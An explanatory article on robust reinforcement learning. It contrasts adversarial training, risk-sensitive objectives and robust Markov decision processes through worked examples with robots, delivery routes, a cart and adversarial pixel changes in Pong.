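# Adversarial and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning for robust policies, and how they differ from robust Markov decision processes

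## Background: why trained policies fail when conditions change

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, by trial and error. Each action is followed by a numerical reward, and training shifts the policy toward actions that bring more total reward. Much of this training happens in a simulator because experimenting on real robots is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. A policy that does very well in the simulator can do badly outside it. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of how to train policies whose performance drops less when conditions change.

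### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent (the robot or program that acts) is in some state s and takes an action a. It then moves to a random next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and receives a reward r(s, a, s′). P is called the transition kernel. Its probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property. A reward that arrives t steps later counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1.

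The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards. It is a random quantity: the same policy produces different returns on different runs. The value function v(s) gives the mean return from state s onward. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest mean return on one particular kernel, the nominal model, which is whatever simulator or table of estimated probabilities the training uses. The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation:

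v(s) = max over a of Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × ( r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) )

The value of a state is thus the highest expected sum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that with finitely many states and actions, this equation has exactly one solution, and that a policy with one fixed action per state achieves these values from every starting state.

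Take a walking robot with two states, upright and fallen. A fallen robot stays down and earns nothing, so v(fallen) = 0. An upright robot can walk slowly, for a reward of 1 per step and no risk, or fast, for a reward of 2 per step and a 10% chance that the step ends in a fall. With γ = 0.9, the equation for the upright state is

v = max( 1 + 0.9v, 2 + 0.9 × (0.9v + 0.1 × 0) ) = max( 1 + 0.9v, 2 + 0.81v )

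Always walking slowly gives v = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Always walking fast gives v = 2 / (1 − 0.81), or about 10.53. Substituting 10.53 for v on the right-hand side gives 10.53 for the fast option and 10.47 for the slow one, so walking fast is optimal. Value iteration converges to the same number by starting from v = 0 and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, which gives 2, 3.62, 4.93, and so on. Each pass reduces the error to at most nine tenths of its previous size.

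A small error in the estimated fall rate can change which choice is best. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one and a fast step ends in a fall 20% of the time, fast walking is worth 2 / (1 − 0.72), about 7.14, while slow walking is still worth 10. Slow walking becomes the better choice once the fall rate exceeds one in nine, or about 11%. If the 10% estimate came from a log of 100 fast steps with ten falls, its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 5% to 18%, with that threshold well inside it. The Bellman equation treats P as exact, however little data it was estimated from. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) reports that the practice at the time was to estimate the probabilities from historical data, ignore the statistical error and compute the optimal policy as if the estimate were the truth.

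### How a policy that is best in the simulator goes wrong

In robotics, a wrong kernel is one of the main causes of failure. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources of error. Friction, mass and inertia are hard to measure and can drift over time. Simulators tend to treat robot limbs as perfectly rigid and to simplify contact between surfaces. They rarely model the battery, so a real motor may deliver less torque than the simulated one just when the robot accelerates hardest. *Physical AI* (2026) adds actuator delays and gear slack, and notes that feedback amplifies any such gap, because a small early error puts the robot in a slightly wrong state from which it takes its next action.

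Training can make this worse because it favours whatever scores highest in the simulator, including movements that score well only because of a flaw in the simulated physics. For this reason, Aljalbout and colleagues separate the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulator and the real world, from the performance gap, which is the difference between one policy's mean returns in them. Nobody can remove the reality gap entirely, and removing it is unnecessary if the policy works despite the differences. But a small performance gap is not a sufficient goal on its own, because a robot that never moves may score equally badly in both environments and so have no gap.

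Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give an early example of a trained policy failing when conditions change. They trained two controllers, one by a standard method and one against a simulated disturbance, to swing up a simulated pendulum that weighed 1 kg and had a friction coefficient of 0.01. The disturbance-trained controller needed more swings under these conditions. But when they raised the weight to 3 kg and the friction to 0.3, it was the only one that could still swing the pendulum up. This is one simulated task, and both parameters changed together, so the result does not show which change made the standard controller fail.

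One remedy, dynamics randomisation, is to vary the simulator during training. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes it as maximising the mean return over a range of physical parameters. But a policy can have a good mean return over many simulators and still fail in a few of them. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) argue that neither dynamics randomisation nor existing adversarial methods fully solve the problem.

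A policy may also fail when the transition kernel is right but the agent misreads the state. According to *Physical AI*, a robot with a sensing gap typically carries out a correct plan at the wrong place or time, or fails only under certain lighting. Neural network policies are particularly vulnerable to sensing errors because small distortions of the input can change the chosen action. *Physical AI* also describes a simulator that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. A more robust policy would not fix this separate fault, because the reward is wrong and has to be rewritten.

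The third cause is that standard training maximizes the mean return and ignores how much returns vary, so a policy can fail even when its model is accurate. Suppose the robot's 10% fall rate is exactly right. Slow walking returns 10 on every run. Fast walking has a higher mean, but the robot falls at the first step on one run in ten and collects 2, and on about 47% of runs it falls within six steps and collects less than 10. *Risk and Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Mannor, 2019) illustrates the problem with two even bets, one for $1 and one for $1,000. Both have a mean of zero, but few people would be indifferent between them. Mannor also compared two ways of training a policy for the video game Tetris. Standard training reached a mean score of 451, against 414 for training on the worst outcomes. Averaged over only the worst runs, the standard policy scored 323 and the other scored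 394.

Finally, a policy may fail because an opponent is trying to defeat it. The review *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an experiment in which Michael Littman trained players for a small two-player soccer game on a grid. Some used ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action without considering the opponent's choices. Others used a minimax version, which assumes that the opponent will pick the most damaging reply. All of them did well against an opponent that moved at random. Littman then fixed each player's policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The ordinary learners won no games, while the minimax learners still won about 35%. A fixed, predictable policy is easy to exploit, like always playing rock in rock, paper, scissors. The minimax assumption also had a drawback, because among players trained against a random opponent, the ordinary learner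 did better when tested against one.

### Chance and model uncertainty

A robot can fall because the floor is slippery or because it is unlucky. The two falls look the same to an observer, but they call for different remedies, as an example with two coins shows.

The first coin is fair, and the person betting on it knows that, so more tosses will not help predict the next one. This is chance, or aleatoric uncertainty. The second coin has an unknown bias and might land heads 40% of the time, or 60%. Doubt about the bias is model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty. More tosses reduce it, though chance remains even once the bias is clear. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) states that the error of the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses. For a nearly fair coin, the typical error is about 5 percentage points after 100 tosses and half a point after 10,000.

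The difference between bad luck and a wrong model grows with repetition. Someone who bets a dollar on heads 100 times with the fair coin breaks even on average, give or take about $10. Over 10,000 bets the typical swing is $100, or a cent per bet. If the second coin really lands heads 40% of the time, the same bets lose $20 on average over 100 tosses and $2,000 over 10,000. Luck largely cancels out over many tosses, but the average loss from a wrong model is the same on every bet, so it adds up. Luck can only cancel out if the game continues, however. A robot that falls and cannot get up has no later steps in which to recover, so chance alone can be reason enough for caution.

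Whether something counts as chance or as missing knowledge depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that an observer who knew a coin's full physical state could predict the toss with better than even odds, so what had counted as chance would become missing knowledge. People who build simulators make a similar choice about friction. It counts as chance, and belongs to the transition kernel, if the simulator draws a new value from a known distribution at every step, but it is model uncertainty if it has one unknown value for the whole run. Terms also vary. Iyengar uses "uncertainty" only for random quantities with known probabilities, and "ambiguity" when the probabilities are unknown.

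### Origins

MDPs date from the late 1940s and the 1950s, when researchers used them for problems such as managing an inventory. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, added risk aversion. They maximised the certain equivalent instead of the mean return. The certain equivalent is the sure amount a decision maker would accept in exchange for the random return. They assumed constant risk sensitivity, meaning that adding a fixed sum to every outcome doesn't change which gamble is preferred. Apart from plain averaging, only an exponential utility function has that property, so this line of work is called exponential utility. They gave a value iteration procedure for processes of finite length and, for endless ones, a policy iteration procedure that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

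Control engineers came to the problem from the side of modelling error. In H-infinity control, which emerged in the 1980s, they represent the mismatch between model and machine as an outside disturbance w that produces an unwanted error z. If the controller keeps the amplification from w to z at or below some factor κ, a result called the small gain theorem guarantees that the system stays stable under every stable modelling error whose own amplification is less than 1/κ. Finding such a controller amounts to solving a game. The controller tries to make the following quantity small and the disturbance tries to make it large:

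∫ ( |z|² − κ²|w|² ) dt

The second term penalizes the disturbance for its size, so that an enormous push brings no advantage. If κ is too small, the game has no solution. Morimoto and Doya brought this game into reinforcement learning in a 2000 conference paper, followed by a journal version in 2005. They added the penalty to the reward and trained an "actor" and a "disturber" together, both using the same estimate of the value function. On a simplified, linear version of the pendulum, the two came close to the solution calculated from H-infinity theory. Research on this approach continues with *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025), which trains deep networks on the same kind of game to fly a quadrotor.

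Robust MDPs go back at least to 1973, when Satia and Lave let the transition probabilities range over a set. Two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, gave the subject its modern form. Iyengar identified a condition on the set under which a worst-case version of the Bellman equation holds. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a short version of their 2005 paper, Nilim and El Ghaoui described a game between a controller and "nature", which picks the transition probabilities from a set built from data. They showed that, for sets of a suitable statistical form, the worst-case calculation takes only a logarithmic factor more computation than the ordinary one, which removed a practical objection to robust MDPs.

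Three approaches developed from this early work. Adversarial reinforcement learning trains the policy against an adversary that acts to lower the policy's return. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning scores a policy on its whole distribution of returns instead of the mean alone. A robust Markov decision process optimises the policy for the worst transition kernel in a set of possible ones.

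## Deciding what the policy must withstand: bad luck, an opponent or a wrong model

Risk-sensitive training, adversarial training and the robust MDP each maximise a different quantity, so the choice between them depends on what is likely to go wrong. Write π for the policy, P for the transition kernel, R for the return and E for the mean. The three objectives are:

- risk-sensitive: maximise over π the score ρ(R), where π acts in one known kernel P
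- adversarial: maximise over π the minimum over ν in N of E[R], where π and ν both act in one known kernel P
- robust MDP: maximise over π the minimum over P in 𝒫 of E[R], where π acts alone in P

The risk measure ρ turns a distribution of returns into one number. The adversary's policy is ν, and N contains every adversary policy that stays within a budget, which limits how hard or how often the adversary may interfere. The uncertainty set 𝒫 contains every kernel that might be the true one.

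### What each objective takes for granted

The risk-sensitive objective suits a designer who trusts the model's probabilities but wants to limit the risk from chance variation between runs. One simple choice of ρ is the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which Mannor describes as safety against "unluckiness". Another is the entropic risk measure, −(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θR)], in which a larger θ means more aversion to risk. Its result is in the same units as the return, so a guaranteed return of 80 scores 80 for any θ.

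More data would make the estimated odds here more accurate but would not make the runs more alike. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) traces the differences between runs to random rewards, random transitions and the policy's random choices. The designer can remove the last of these by making the policy always take the same action in a given state, but the other two come from the environment.

In the adversarial objective, a second player deliberately works against the controller. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) sets this up as a zero-sum game in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's. The designer takes the nominal kernel and the adversary's budget as known, while the adversary's moves vary. The adversary chooses them during the run, usually after seeing the current state. Data collected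 without interference are of little use for predicting what an opponent would do. Records of real attacks can help to set the budget, but an opponent may change tactics once the policy is fixed, as Littman's challengers did in the soccer game.

In a robust MDP, the transition kernel itself is uncertain. Grand-Clément gives a simple uncertainty set containing all kernels whose every entry lies within some ε of the estimated probability, with a smaller ε for transitions that appear more often in the data. In the standard model, nature picks the worst kernel in the set before the run starts, and that kernel stays fixed throughout. More data shrink the set, which narrows the gap between the worst-case kernel and the true one.

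A robust MDP protects against a wrong model but not against bad luck. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, call its decision maker "risk neutral but ambiguity averse", using "ambiguity" in Iyengar's sense. Once nature has picked a kernel, only the mean return counts. A sure payment of 95 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of 9,500 are therefore equally good, provided that probability is known for certain. The adversarial objective above is also risk neutral, because it scores a policy by its mean return.

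| | Risk-sensitive | Adversarial | Robust MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | the kernel | the nominal kernel and the adversary's budget | a set that contains the kernel |
| Varies | the outcome of each run | the adversary's moves | the kernel |
| Who chooses | chance, at known odds | a player working against the policy | nature, assumed to pick the worst |
| When | at every step | at every step | once, before the run |
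| Attitude to luck | averse | neutral | neutral |
| Effect of more data | better odds, same luck | at most a better idea of the budget | a smaller set |

In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) distinguish the first and last columns by what the risk measure is applied to. A risk-averse MDP has one kernel and applies the risk measure to the return, which varies from run to run. Under model uncertainty, they first average over runs to get one mean return per kernel, then apply the risk measure across kernels. The robust MDP is the extreme case in which the risk measure takes the lowest of these mean returns.

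A designer can treat model uncertainty less pessimistically, for example by averaging over the kernels or using a low percentile, but these objectives are harder to compute. Benyamine and colleagues consider risk measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes and never give a better outcome a lower score. They prove that if the kernel is unknown but fixed, only the worst case and the best case satisfy a Bellman equation in general. If a new kernel is drawn at every step, the mean does too. This is a computational reason to optimise against the worst kernel, and it has no bearing on whether a designer should be that pessimistic.

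### Why the timing matters

The choice in the timing row can change the answer considerably. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément's notes, a robot comes to a fork. One branch leads to a prize worth 1 and the other to nothing, and both then lead back to the fork. The robot does not know which branch has the prize. Each trip out and back takes two steps, and the discount factor is 0.9.

If the layout is fixed before the start, the robot can choose at random on its first visit, see what it gets, and go the right way on every later visit. This guarantees a mean return of about 4.29. If an opponent can move the prize before each visit, what the robot learned last time is useless, and the most it can guarantee is about 2.37, by tossing a coin every time. If the opponent can move the prize after seeing which way the robot has turned, the guarantee is 0.

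The controller can thus learn an unknown during the run if it stays fixed, but not if an opponent keeps changing it. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) examine 36 combinations of what the controller and the adversary may know and do in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They link the failures of the worst-case Bellman equation to the controller's ability to learn about its adversary over time. A policy that reacts only to the current state cannot use what the controller has learned.

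### Three routes

The following example shows how the objectives can disagree. A delivery robot has three routes, and the return is whatever the delivery pays.

- Route A pays 100 with probability 0.95 and nothing otherwise. Many real trips have confirmed the 0.95.
- Route B pays 92 every time in the simulator. Its true probability of success is known only to lie between 0.7 and 1, and a failed trip pays nothing.
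- Route C always pays 80.

There may also be an adversary that can push the robot. A push reduces the mean payment to 40 on route A, 50 on route B and 75 on route C.

| Objective | Route A | Route B | Route C | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean in the simulator | 95 | 92 | 80 | A |
| Entropic risk measure, θ = 0.05 | 57.5 | 92 | 80 | B |
| Entropic risk measure, θ = 0.001 | 94.8 | 92 | 80 | A |
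| Mean under the worst model | 95 | 64.4 | 80 | A |
| Mean under the adversary's push | 40 | 50 | 75 | C |

The entropic score of route A at θ = 0.05 comes from

−(1/0.05) × ln( 0.95 × e^(−5) + 0.05 × e^0 ) = −20 × ln(0.0564) ≈ 57.5

In the average inside the logarithm, a trip that pays nothing counts e^5, or about 148, times as much as one that pays 100, so one failure in twenty lowers route A's score by almost 40 points. Routes B and C never fail in the simulator, so they keep their full 92 and 80. At θ = 0.001, a failed trip counts only about 1.1 times as much as a successful one, so route A loses only a quarter of a point and is again the best route. The best route changes from A to B at a θ of about 0.0094. Calling a policy "risk-sensitive" is therefore not very informative without θ and the unit of reward. If the payments were in cents instead of dollars, the same attitude to risk would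 need a θ one hundred times smaller.

In the worst-model row, route B's value is 0.7 × 92 = 64.4, while route A's stays at 95 because its 0.95 chance of success is not in doubt. Route A is best even though it fails on one trip in twenty, because the robust MDP is risk-neutral. This objective does not protect an operator who cannot tolerate a failed trip.

The risk-sensitive choice has the opposite weakness. Route B scores 92 only because the calculation assumes the simulator is correct. If the true success rate is 0.7, the entropic score of route B at θ = 0.05 is 23.6, the lowest of the three. Risk aversion led the operator to give up a route with a known 5% failure rate for one whose failure rate could be as high as 30%. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) warns that applying a method for model uncertainty to a risk-sensitive objective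 is not enough to fix this.

Route C is best against the adversary because it loses only 5 points when pushed, but that result depends on the adversary's budget. If the adversary can push on only one trip in ten, the means for routes A, B and C are 89.5, 87.8 and 79.5, so route A is best. Route B is best when pushes affect between about 23% and about 32% of trips, and route C is best above that.

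The size of the uncertainty set matters in the same way. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) uses a parameter ω that runs from 0, where the decision maker treats the estimated probabilities as correct, to 1, where every conceivable probability is allowed. At ω = 1, the set would include certain failure for both route A and route B, so both would score 0 and the data on route A would make no difference.

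### What more data would change

Suppose the 0.95 for route A came from 19 successes in 20 trips. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval would be about 0.75, so the worst-model score would be about 75 and route C would be the best choice. With 1,900 successes in 2,000 trips, the lower end would be about 0.94 and route A would be best again. The extra trips change which route is best under the robust MDP, although route A still fails one time in twenty.

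For route B, the source of the data matters more than the amount. A million more simulator runs would all return 92, and we would still know only that the true success rate lies between 0.7 and 1. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a general version of this point with a small construction. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin tosses, while a hidden bit fixes the label in a second region. A single sample from the second region reveals the bit, which no number of samples from the first can do. Young also finds that when a small fraction of the data comes from the informative region, the data are almost no use until the number of samples reaches roughly one over that fraction. If one logged trip in 10,000 used the real route B, a log of 1,000 trips would be of little help.

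A few real trips would help much more. If 22 in a row succeeded, a one-sided 95% lower bound on route B's success rate would be about 0.87, and its worst-model score would rise to just over 80, slightly ahead of route C. A risk-neutral operator would still waste money on these trips, because route B's payoff can never exceed 92 and route A averages 95. The trips would matter a great deal to an operator using θ = 0.05, who should prefer route B to route C only if route B succeeds more than about 99.2% of the time, but 22 trips are far too few to establish that.

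### Choosing a tool for the danger

The danger a policy must withstand and the method used to train it are separate choices. A designer may train against an adversary even when no opponent exists, to produce difficult conditions. The fixed-wing aircraft study, for example, treats uncertainties as adversarial because training against random disturbances often needs a lot of data before the controller becomes robust. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the MDP's parameters among the things the adversary can change, so the adversary plays much the same role as nature in a robust MDP.

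*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the trade-off between robust Q-learning and a learned adversary. Robust Q-learning, which puts the worst case into the usual update of action values, needs an explicit uncertainty set and gives exact worst-case guarantees for problems small enough to fit in a table. A learned adversary needs no such set and works for continuous control, but it comes with no formal guarantee because training may not have found the worst case.

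Protection against one danger does not necessarily carry over to the others. In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved that a training bonus for visiting many different states is exactly equivalent to guarding against a certain set of altered rewards. In a manipulation task, policies trained with the bonus often got around an obstacle that the researchers had placed on the best path. But they also proved that bonuses of this kind cannot exactly solve any robust MDP with an uncertain transition kernel, and that they can make risk-averse performance arbitrarily worse. Some objectives are exactly equivalent under particular conditions, so a designer has to check those conditions before substituting one method for another.

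### Questions to ask before training

1. Do failures in the real environment occur as often as the simulator predicts? If the simulator predicts 5% and real trials give 5%, the failures are bad luck and a risk-sensitive objective addresses them. If the simulator predicts none and real trials give 15%, the model is wrong, and more aversion to risk inside that simulator will not reveal the missing failures. Without real trials, designers often measure how much several separately trained networks disagree. Young shows that this can mislead: in one experiment the disagreement shrank about a thousandfold while the true uncertainty stayed the same.

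2. Would the source of trouble behave differently if the policy changed? Gravel does not respond to a robot's habits, but a competitor does. Wang and colleagues give the example of a bidding program trained in second-price advertising auctions, where bidding one's true value is a sound strategy, and then used in first-price auctions, where it is not. Rival bidders may also adapt to the program's past bids. They recommend an adversary that can react to the whole history in such cases, and also when the environment has hidden variables that the simulator leaves out.

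3. Does the unknown stay the same throughout a run? The weight of a parcel does, so a policy with some memory can work it out after a few steps and adjust. Demand for a product may shift from day to day, and Wang and colleagues suggest an adversary that can choose new probabilities at each step for problems like that. Treating a fixed unknown as if it could change at any moment gives up the gains from learning, as the robot at the fork showed.

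4. Can anyone collect the missing data, and would the data alter the decision? Twenty-two trips on route B may cost less than a more cautious policy would lose over a year. If the trips are dangerous, or concern an event that has never happened, the designer has to plan for the whole range.

5. How many runs will there be, and what does a bad one cost? Over 10,000 trips, the average payment on route A will almost certainly be within a point of 95, so a large fleet can ignore the risk. An operator who would lose the only robot in a failed trip cannot.

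6. Can the designer defend a limit? Both worst-case objectives need one, whether it is a range for the floor's friction or a maximum force for a push. Wang and colleagues warn that a weak adversary may miss changes the policy will really meet, while an overly strong one makes it prepare for unrealistic conditions and become too cautious to be useful. A risk-sensitive objective needs a number as well, and the designer can test a proposed θ by asking what sure payment would be as good as route A. Someone who answers 94 has a θ far below 0.05.

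## Choosing what the adversary may do, and how strongly

Training against an adversary first requires deciding what the adversary can interfere with and how strongly. An adversary that pushes a robot prepares it for different problems than one that distorts its camera image.

### The zero-sum Markov game

The usual setting is the two-player zero-sum Markov game, which is an MDP with a second player. At each step, both players see the state s, then the agent chooses an action a and the adversary an action b, neither knowing the other's choice. The next state follows a kernel P(s′ | s, a, b). The agent receives the reward r(s, a, b) and the adversary receives −r(s, a, b). The agent looks for the policy π with the highest mean return against the most damaging adversary policy ν, which is the adversarial objective given earlier.

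If both players may randomise, then under fairly general conditions the order in which they commit to policies does not matter. The resulting pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. If each player must pick one fixed action per state, the order can matter. An ordinary MDP never requires randomness, so a designer who moves from an MDP to a game may need to switch to a randomised policy.

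Exact solutions are rarely practical. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) say that the computation a standard method needs grows exponentially with the size of the action sets, so they train the two players in turns.

### Forces on the body

Pinto and colleagues gave their adversary forces to apply at chosen points on simulated robots. It could push a one-legged hopper on the foot, a two-legged walker on both feet, and a running "half-cheetah" on the torso and both feet. If the motors produce a force F, the simulator computes the motion from

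F + w, with |w| ≤ w_max

where w is the adversary's push and w_max is its budget. The adversary needn't have the same abilities as the robot. A designer who knows that a robot trips easily can aim the pushes at its feet.

Pinto and colleagues also claim, more broadly, that errors in the model can be treated as extra forces. For instance, higher friction than expected acts like a force at the points of contact, opposing the motion. If this is right, a policy that withstands pushes should also withstand errors in the simulator.

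A cart on a level track shows how far the claim holds. The simulated cart has a mass of 1 kg, but the real one weighs 1.2 kg and accelerates at up to 5 m/s². With a motor force F, the real cart's acceleration u satisfies 1.2u = F. For the 1 kg model to move in the same way, an extra force w must satisfy u = F + w. Therefore

w = −0.2u

and at 5 m/s² the heavier cart behaves like the model with a force of 1 N holding it back. A policy that guarantees some return against every possible pattern of pushes up to 1 N guarantees at least that return on the heavier cart.

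The reverse is not true, because extra mass resists only changes of speed. When the motor is off, w is zero and a stationary cart stays where it is, but the adversary can still push with its full 1 N and move the model 2 metres in two seconds. The two also differ when the cart speeds up at 5 m/s² for one second and then brakes at the same rate. The force that stands in for the extra mass takes 2.5 joules from the cart in the first second and returns them in the second, whereas an adversary that pushes backwards with 1 N over the same 5 metres takes 5 joules and returns none. Training against this adversary prepares the policy for events that no error in the mass could cause, and may make the policy more cautious than the real cart requires.

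The same budget is also too small for some other errors. If the motor responds one step late, the cart receives the previous command instead of the current one. The effect is the same as adding a force equal to the difference between the two commands. This motor can produce 6 N in either direction, so the difference is 12 N when it switches from full forward to full reverse. A policy trained with a budget set from the uncertainty about mass may therefore not be robust to delay.

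### The agent's own action

An adversary can also interfere between the policy's decision and its execution. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two versions. In the probabilistic version, the adversary takes over with probability α, so the executed action follows the mixture

(1 − α) π(a | s) + α ν(a | s)

In the noisy version, the adversary alters every action a little, and the executed action is

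(1 − α) a + α b

They compare the probabilistic version to a sudden push and the noisy version to a constant force, such as the effect of a wrong mass. The heavier cart fits the noisy version exactly. It moves as the model would if the model received five sixths of each command (F/1.2), which is the noisy version with α = 1/6 and an adversary that always outputs zero. A hostile adversary with the same α can add up to 1 N in either direction, so the earlier objection applies too.

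Tessler and colleagues prove that the probabilistic version always has an optimal policy with one fixed action per state, while the noisy version may require randomness. For example, a car with an obstacle straight ahead might have steering commands from −1 to 1, a reward equal to the square of the steering carried out, and an α of one half. In the noisy version, the adversary can cancel any command it can predict, so no fixed command guarantees a reward above 0. If the car chooses between full left and full right with equal probability, the adversary cannot cancel both, and the car's average reward is at least 0.25. In the probabilistic version, the car can steer full left every time. Half of its commands get through, so its average reward is at least 0.5.

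To choose α, Tessler and colleagues trained hoppers with values from 0.01 to 0.2, using five random seeds per value. They then removed the adversary and tested the policies on body masses not used in training. The probabilistic version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy version was often competitive, but its results showed no clear relation to α. With settings carried over from the hopper, both versions beat ordinary training on most of the other robots, even without disturbances. On the inverted pendulum, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training, possibly because the adversary was too strong for any policy to keep the pole balanced. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019), however, reports that the probabilistic version lacked robustness in its own experiments.

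The probabilistic version is also a special case of a robust MDP, because mixing in the adversary's actions also mixes in the transitions and rewards those actions produce. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) relates it to uncertainty sets based on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the adversary takes over with probability α, the distribution of executed actions is at most α from the intended one.

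A more recent variant adds a bounded error δ to the full command. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, limit each component of δ to ε and evaluate a policy against the worst errors with the equation

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E over s′ of [ min over δ of E over a′ of Q(s′, a′ + δ) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the mean return after taking action a in state s, and a′ is the policy's next action. Taking the minimum requires no separately trained adversary, because a few gradient steps on Q are enough to find a damaging δ. Nie and colleagues then train on a weighted average of this minimum and the ordinary value, so the designer chooses the weight on performance under attack as well as ε.

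### What the agent observes

Sensor errors call for a different model because the agent no longer sees the true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call theirs the state-adversarial MDP. In state s, the adversary shows the agent a state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s), typically the states close to s. The agent acts on what it sees, but the world continues from the true state:

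a ~ π(· | ν(s)), with ν(s) in B(s), and s′ ~ P(· | s, a)

For a fixed policy, a Bellman equation gives the value under the worst such adversary. Finding the best policy is harder, and a policy that is best from every starting state may not exist. Zhang and colleagues prove this using an example with three states and two actions, A1 and A2. In state 1 only A2 earns a reward of 1, and in states 2 and 3 only A1 does. With γ = 0.99 and no adversary, the best policy is worth 100 from every state. An adversary that may show any state in place of any other can make this policy choose wrongly every time, which reduces its value to 0. A policy that ignores its observations and picks each action with equal probability is worth 50 from every state. Always choosing A1 is worth 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1, because A1 earns nothing there and leads back to state 1.

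No policy that relies only on the current observation can match the better of these results from every starting state, so the designer has to decide which starting states matter most. A policy worth 100 from state 2 must play A1 whatever it observes, and therefore earns nothing from state 1, where the coin toss would be worth 50.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) notes that when the state is partly hidden, the best policy typically depends on past as well as current observations, so a policy with memory may do better. In *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) go further and estimate the probability of each true state that could have produced an observation. They object that training for the worst possible observation sacrifices too much performance when there is no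 attack.

Even a tiny budget can matter. When Zhang and colleagues changed each pixel in the video game Pong by at most 1/255 of its range, a standard policy's score fell from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest. Training with attacks on half of the frames left the score under attack at −21 and lowered the score without attacks to about 10. A penalty on policies whose actions change between neighbouring observations kept the score at 21 with and without attacks.

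The theoretical support for this penalty is a bound on how much return an attack can cost. The loss is at most

2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × r_max × D

where r_max is the largest reward in absolute value and D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at a permitted false one. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of D is about 19,800, yet no attack can cost more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if attacks shift the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. It is a reason to prefer smooth policies, but rarely a useful guarantee.

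Smoothness alone also doesn't account for the later consequences of a misreading. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* gives the example of an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. In fog the wide bridge may be the better choice, but to discover that, the agent has to look several steps ahead.

### Physical parameters

The adversary may instead change the simulator's settings, such as mass or friction. In the notation of *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, the parameters become

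ω = ω₀ + ηA

where ω₀ holds the nominal values, η is the size of the change, and each entry of A is −1 or +1. This is the most direct way to represent a wrong model. For the cart, an adversary that picks a mass between 1 and 1.2 kg before each run produces only errors that could really occur.

The result depends on how often the adversary can change the environment's parameters. If it can pick new values at every step, it can time the changes to do the most damage, for example by making a cart heavier whenever it needs to brake. If it chooses once per run, the task usually remains possible, but training may miss weaknesses that appear only when a disturbance comes at a particular moment. A middle option is to limit how fast the parameters can change, which suits gradual changes such as tyre wear or a battery running down.

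Pinto and colleagues preferred an adversary that applies forces because they considered it infeasible to list every parameter that might differ in the real world. That is a good argument when the designer does not know what is wrong with the simulator. If the designer is unsure about only a few measurable quantities, an adversary that varies those quantities is easier to justify.

### Too weak and too strong

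With a budget of zero, adversarial training is ordinary training. An adversary that can push the cart with 6 N can cancel the motor, so no policy can move the cart. Learning becomes difficult well below 6 N, because an agent that fails whatever it tries gets about the same reward for every action and has nothing to learn from. Pinto and colleagues found that very large forces made learning unstable.

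A budget also means little without its units and the way it measures size. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write the usual limit on a change from observation x to x′ as

‖x − x′‖_p ≤ ε

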